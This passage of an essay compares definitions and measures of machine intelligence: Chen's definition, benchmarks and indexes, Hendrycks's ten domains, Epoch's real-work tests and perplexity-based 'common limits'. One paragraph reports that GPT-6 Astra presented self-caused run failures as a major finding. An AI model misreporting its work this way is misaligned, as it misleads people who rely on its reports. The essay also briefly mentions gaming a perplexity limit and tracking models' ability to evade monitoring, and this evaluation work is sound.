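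Chen's two signs of fruitfulness are also rather far from Carnap's requirement. Sprint times would easily pass both, since we can measure them with a stopwatch and someone who wins on the track will probably also be faster when running for a bus. The link between IQ and length of life is some of the best evidence that IQ scores are fruitful, but it has little to do with reflection, because living to eighty isn't a situation similar to an IQ test. Chen says the two signs don't define fruitfulness, but they are all he uses to judge it apart from a definition's general influence on research.

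Chen's advantage in similarity to ordinary usage is more genuine. Requiring an agent to benefit from its predictions excludes weather forecasts, and requiring it to predict excludes tardigrades. The farmer who can't read still counts as intelligent, since he has to foresee the weather and act on it. But Chen chose cases that suit his definition. A scholar who deciphers an ancient inscription shows intelligence without predicting the future in any ordinary sense. Chen treats answering a test question as predicting the best answer, and he could treat deciphering the same way. But if every correct answer is a prediction, requiring prediction no longer excludes much.

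If we apply Chen's objections equally to all these definitions, his proposal still fits ordinary usage better than prediction alone, but it keeps little of its advantage in fruitfulness over problem solving and reward. By these criteria, the definitions are much closer in merit than he suggests.

Chen's proposal also has an awkward result for the comparison he set out to make. He concludes that widely used AI agents aren't intelligent because they lack spontaneous prediction or the ability to benefit. He defends this by saying that people today often see them as lacking intelligence, but that is a belief about machines rather than a rule for using the word, and it may change as machines change. AI agents can now plan long pieces of work and revise the plan when a step fails, which looks much like spontaneous prediction. Chen adds that no one can yet use his definition to measure the intelligence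 of today's AI systems, although he rated it highly for testability.

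## Test scores as a definition of machine intelligence

Nobody can yet score an AI model's intelligence in Chen's sense, but developers test each new language model on dozens of benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The firm Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into one number and calls it the Intelligence Index. Like Boring's 1923 definition, this name applies "intelligence" to whatever a set of tests measures.

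Boring's argument works about as well for models as it did for people. Models differ widely in their scores, usually get similar scores when retested, and rank in roughly the same order on many different tests. So the tests probably measure one or more capacities, but, as with people, this doesn't show that those capacities should be called intelligence.

### IQ tests for machines

Chen complains that journalists keep judging AI by IQ tests and college entrance exams, and mislead the public by ignoring how machines differ from people. Psychologists collected the norms for IQ tests from people who worked alone, once, within a time limit. A program that solves as many matrix puzzles as the top 2% of adults would get an IQ of about 130 under those norms, but it may have answered in a second or tried a thousand times, and the norms include no adjustment for that.

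The program may also have seen the questions before the test. Developers train language models on text from much of the internet, which includes many puzzles and their solutions. A psychologist would discard a child's score after learning that the child had studied the answer key.

Even if the questions are new, we cannot assume that a machine's score on a few puzzles is evidence of its other abilities. A person's score is, because people's scores on different mental tests correlate positively, but the same may not be true of machines. For example, a student who has mastered calculus must be able to remember this week what she learned last week, so her mathematics result is also evidence about her memory. A language model can get full marks in mathematics and be unable to retain anything from yesterday's conversation.

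### Intelligence and achievement

The psychologists Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, make novelty central to their definition. They define artificial intelligence as an artificial system's maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal through computational algorithms. To measure it, they require a standardised task that is new to the system and whose answers experts agree on. They define human intelligence the same way, except that people use perceptual and cognitive processes instead of algorithms.

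Gignac and Szodorai contrast intelligence with achievement, which is what someone has learned to do in a particular field through teaching or practice. Most adults can repeat about seven digits after hearing them once. Two college students practised for around 250 hours and reached 68 and 82 digits, and one of them later reached 106. In another study, people who trained on digits didn't improve at remembering letters. So a high score on a digit test is much weaker evidence of a good memory in general if the person has practised for it. Gignac and Szodorai argue that the same is often true of AI systems' test scores, because developers train the systems on the content of the tests. They concluded in 2024 that the evidence favoured artificial achievement, and perhaps expertise, over artificial intelligence.

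The distinction fits ordinary usage fairly well, since we don't call someone brilliant for reciting a memorised answer. But novelty is a matter of degree. Gignac and Szodorai illustrate objective scoring with a question about the meaning of "ambiguous", which nobody can answer without having encountered the word. Applied strictly, their definition would exclude vocabulary, a standard part of human intelligence tests. Novelty is even harder to judge for a model trained on millions of similar questions.

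Their verdict on AI is also out of date. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models have begun to resolve open mathematical problems. Nobody had published the answers, so the models can't have memorised them. The distinction is still useful, because a high benchmark score could come from either source.

### Hendrycks's ten domains

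A more careful way to use human tests is to start from a theory of what they measure. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that at least matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides these abilities into ten domains taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which combines Carroll's hierarchy of abilities with an earlier theory of fluid and crystallised intelligence. Each domain makes up 10% of the total score, and a system that scores 100% counts as AGI. The table shows the results for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

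| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The tasks range from finding the missing letter in "do_r" to recalling the gist of a film that the user showed the system last weekend. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks and give examples instead of fixing a list of questions, so that anyone can grade a system with the best tests available. They advise rephrasing the questions or asking similar ones to guard against memorised answers. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises the framework because psychologists settled the domains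 in advance, which stops a developer from choosing only those that suit its system. But it notes that the definition doesn't require a system to transfer its abilities to new conditions, a requirement that Gignac and Szodorai would consider essential.

Most objections concern the total. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that scores 90% on speed but can't retain anything new should get nine points towards general intelligence. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) rejects the simple average because it lets strength in one domain make up for weakness in another. Its alternative combines several kinds of average, most of them stricter, and gives GPT-5 about 24%. The strictest rule would count only the lowest domain score, which is zero for both models, so it would show none of the progress between them.

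Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable and that the total can mislead. They say a system that scored 90% overall but had no long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting all ten scores. Ordinary usage doesn't clearly support the critics, because we may still call a person with severe amnesia intelligent even though she can't hold a job.

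The choice of domains matters as much as the weights. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), the theory of human intelligence has sixteen broad abilities, and Hendrycks's team left out six physical or sensory ones, such as touch and smell. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same theory but gives half the weight to sensing and movement. A program with perfect reasoning and no body could score 100% on the Hendrycks scale but only 50% on the LAPITHS scale.

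A deeper problem with borrowing the theory is that psychologists found these abilities by studying how test scores vary from person to person. Such data show how people differ, not which parts any mind must have, and machines may vary in quite different ways. Gignac and Szodorai report a similar point from Jensen, that nobody can find *g* by examining one person.

The definition is closer to what people mean by intelligence than any single test, but it favours people with schooling. The farmer who can't read would get almost nothing for reading and writing and little for mathematics, though he would earn most of the points for storing memories, where GPT-5 got none. Many well-educated adults would also score below 100%, because that requires mastering everything from calculus to musical judgement.

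There is little evidence so far that the score is scientifically useful. Hendrycks and colleagues say it doesn't directly predict automation or economic effects. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* uses the domain scores in a mathematical model of how people and AI affect one another. This is a small sign of scientific use, but the model is not yet a law. The domain scores look more promising than the total. For example, a system that scores zero for storing memories will probably struggle with work that depends on weeks of accumulated experience.

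### Composite indexes

Most published scores for AI models are not based on a theory of abilities. The simplest kind of index is a weighted average of several chosen benchmarks, like the one Artificial Analysis publishes. Suppose one model scores 90 in mathematics and 60 in programming, and another scores 70 and 76. With equal weights, the first model scores higher, by 75 to 73. If programming counts for 60%, the second scores higher, by 73.6 to 72.

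Epoch AI, a research group that studies progress in AI, uses a statistical model for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The model gives each AI system *m* a capability *C* and each benchmark *b* a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α_b*(*C_m* − *D_b*))).

A computer then finds the values that best fit all the published results. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, a system with a capability of 150 should score 50%, one with 160 should score 73%, and one with 170 should score 88%. Researchers can then compare two systems that have taken different tests, as long as results from enough other systems link those tests.

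The units depend on the statistical model, though. The essay *General capability* compares the index with IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in intelligence as one from 115 to 130. The quality of the benchmarks also limits any index. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that when Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks in October 2026, it approved one, found three flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four.

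By Carnap's standard, the index has already been somewhat useful. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Growth in a separate measure by the evaluation group METR, based on how long a task AI can complete, sped up by 40% in October 2024. *General capability* warns that the way people build benchmarks might have caused both results. Researchers design new tests around what current models can nearly do, so the tests are not independent of the models they measure. This resembles Akbay's complaint about IQ tests and teachers' judgements. The claim that the best score grew almost twice as fast also requires equal units, unlike the claim that newer models score higher.

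### A general factor across models

The formula assumes that one number can describe a system's capability, so it can't be evidence for that assumption. To test it, researchers have to look at the correlations between benchmarks, as Spearman did with school marks. In 2024 David Ilić and Gignac did this for 591 language models and found a positive manifold and a general factor. Gignac and Szodorai would define artificial general intelligence (AGI) by this kind of shared variation, so on their account a group of weak systems could show it. Hendrycks's team instead defines AGI as a level that a system reaches.

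Such a factor is easy to misread. If a psychologist tested children aged five to fifteen and ignored their ages, nearly all their abilities would correlate strongly, because older children do better at almost everything. Similarly, newer and larger language models have had more training, and Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies that found many capabilities to be highly correlated with the computing power used in training. The general factor across models may therefore mostly measure how much computing power developers used. Psychologists avoid this problem by comparing children of the same age, and a better test of a general factor in machines would compare models of similar size and date.

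A factor can help with prediction whatever causes it. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six ways of forecasting how well models will do as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. Some of the methods first predict a model's position on the first principal component, the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. They then use that position to predict the model's success as an agent.

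A single score hides differences between the best models that matter to users. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the whole index, but trailed it by 164 to 167 on the software part. Someone choosing a model for programming by its total score would pick the wrong one.

### A check on real work

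Chen wanted a good test result to carry over to similar situations outside the test. Epoch AI checked this with tasks that its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research. Graders used the standards they apply to employees, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch could hand the task over. In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 each met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that a score of 65% still means a failed task, because someone has to find and fix the mistakes. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models with an output limit so tight that 22% of the runs gave no answer, then presented these failures as a major finding about the models.

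Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly tied at the top of Epoch's index, but the graders again gave GPT-6.2 Astra an average of 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempts. A benchmark with one right answer to each question would hardly reveal either fault.

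This is a serious objection to using the index to choose between leading models, but it is little evidence about whether the index predicts performance in general. The index can't separate two models with almost the same score, even if it would easily separate both from GPT-4. There were also only about a dozen tasks, all from one employer.

Another test of professional work puts the top models in the opposite order. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, law and biology. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, though they called it bad at software engineering. They chose fields where they expect the best models to matter most and left out others, such as government. So "real work" doesn't provide a single independent standard either, because the result depends on which fields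 are tested.

These results also make it hard to say whether the models have reached general intelligence in any ordinary sense. Mollick (2026) defines AGI in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people do on a computer, and calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. That seems compatible with Epoch's finding, because a system can do most parts of a job at an expert's level and still fail at the whole job.

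### Perplexity as a yardstick

The latest candidate for a single-number measure of intelligence is a language model's loss, which is calculated without test questions. In pretraining, the first stage of its training, a language model learns to predict text. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A loss of 0.69 therefore gives a perplexity of 2, which means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

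In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026), proposed perplexity as a way to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. Pachocki argues that most other AI methods only harness the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. He also suggests "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, which developers would promise not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he hoped the field would agree to common limits.

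Perplexity has some claim to fruitfulness. OpenAI measured the loss of thirteen of its models on company code that it had kept out of their training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and The Rupture Brief reports that models began to resolve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

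But perplexity leaves out whatever a model learns after pretraining. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for good answers to problems in science, programming and other fields. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss, although they are almost three years apart. Kaplan replied for Anthropic with similar evidence in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). The table gives some of his figures, as reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The last column is Anthropic's index of capability.

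| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 predict text equally well, but their scores on the index differ by 15.5 points. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Text prediction is being judged here against the index, so only readers who think the index is closer to what "capable" means will find the comparison persuasive. That view is reasonable, since people use models to solve problems, not to guess the next token of OpenAI's code.

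Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress perplexity misses. He predicted the scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models on Epoch's index from their loss and release dates. At the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best such models gained 13.3 points a year overall, so about half the progress (6.9/13.3, or 52%) would have continued under a fixed limit on loss. Ivanov doubts that the estimate would apply exactly to the leading companies' models, especially if a limit pushed developers to improve them in other ways.

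Loss is even harder to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models each give the right word a probability of one in four. The first treats the word as one token, so its loss is log 4, or 1.39. The second splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of one half, so its loss per token is 0.69, though it predicted the word no better. Ivanov corrected for this, but companies also measure loss on their own private code, so Kaplan compares only how fast each company's loss falls.

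A developer could also change a model's score without changing what the model can do. Ivanov's example is a model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns that letter a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite on any text that contains a Z, however capable it is otherwise. If perplexity defined intelligence, this model would have none, which nobody would accept. A company could use a less obvious trick to stay within a limit.

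Kaplan objects to basing a limit on perplexity, but he calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A researcher who measures loss to understand training has no reason to distort it, but a company that must stop training at a certain loss does. Kaplan also warns that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. A measure can therefore be useful for science but bad for regulation, just as an IQ score can predict school results but be a poor cutoff for extra teaching.

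Pachocki called a measure based on perplexity "a shared benchmark for general intelligence", but his proposal doesn't depend on that description. According to oaoage, Anthropic wants to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Only the first resembles a measure of intelligence. Two models could be equally intelligent by any definition but differ in how easily they evade monitoring. A limit meant to keep AI under human control has to account for that difference.
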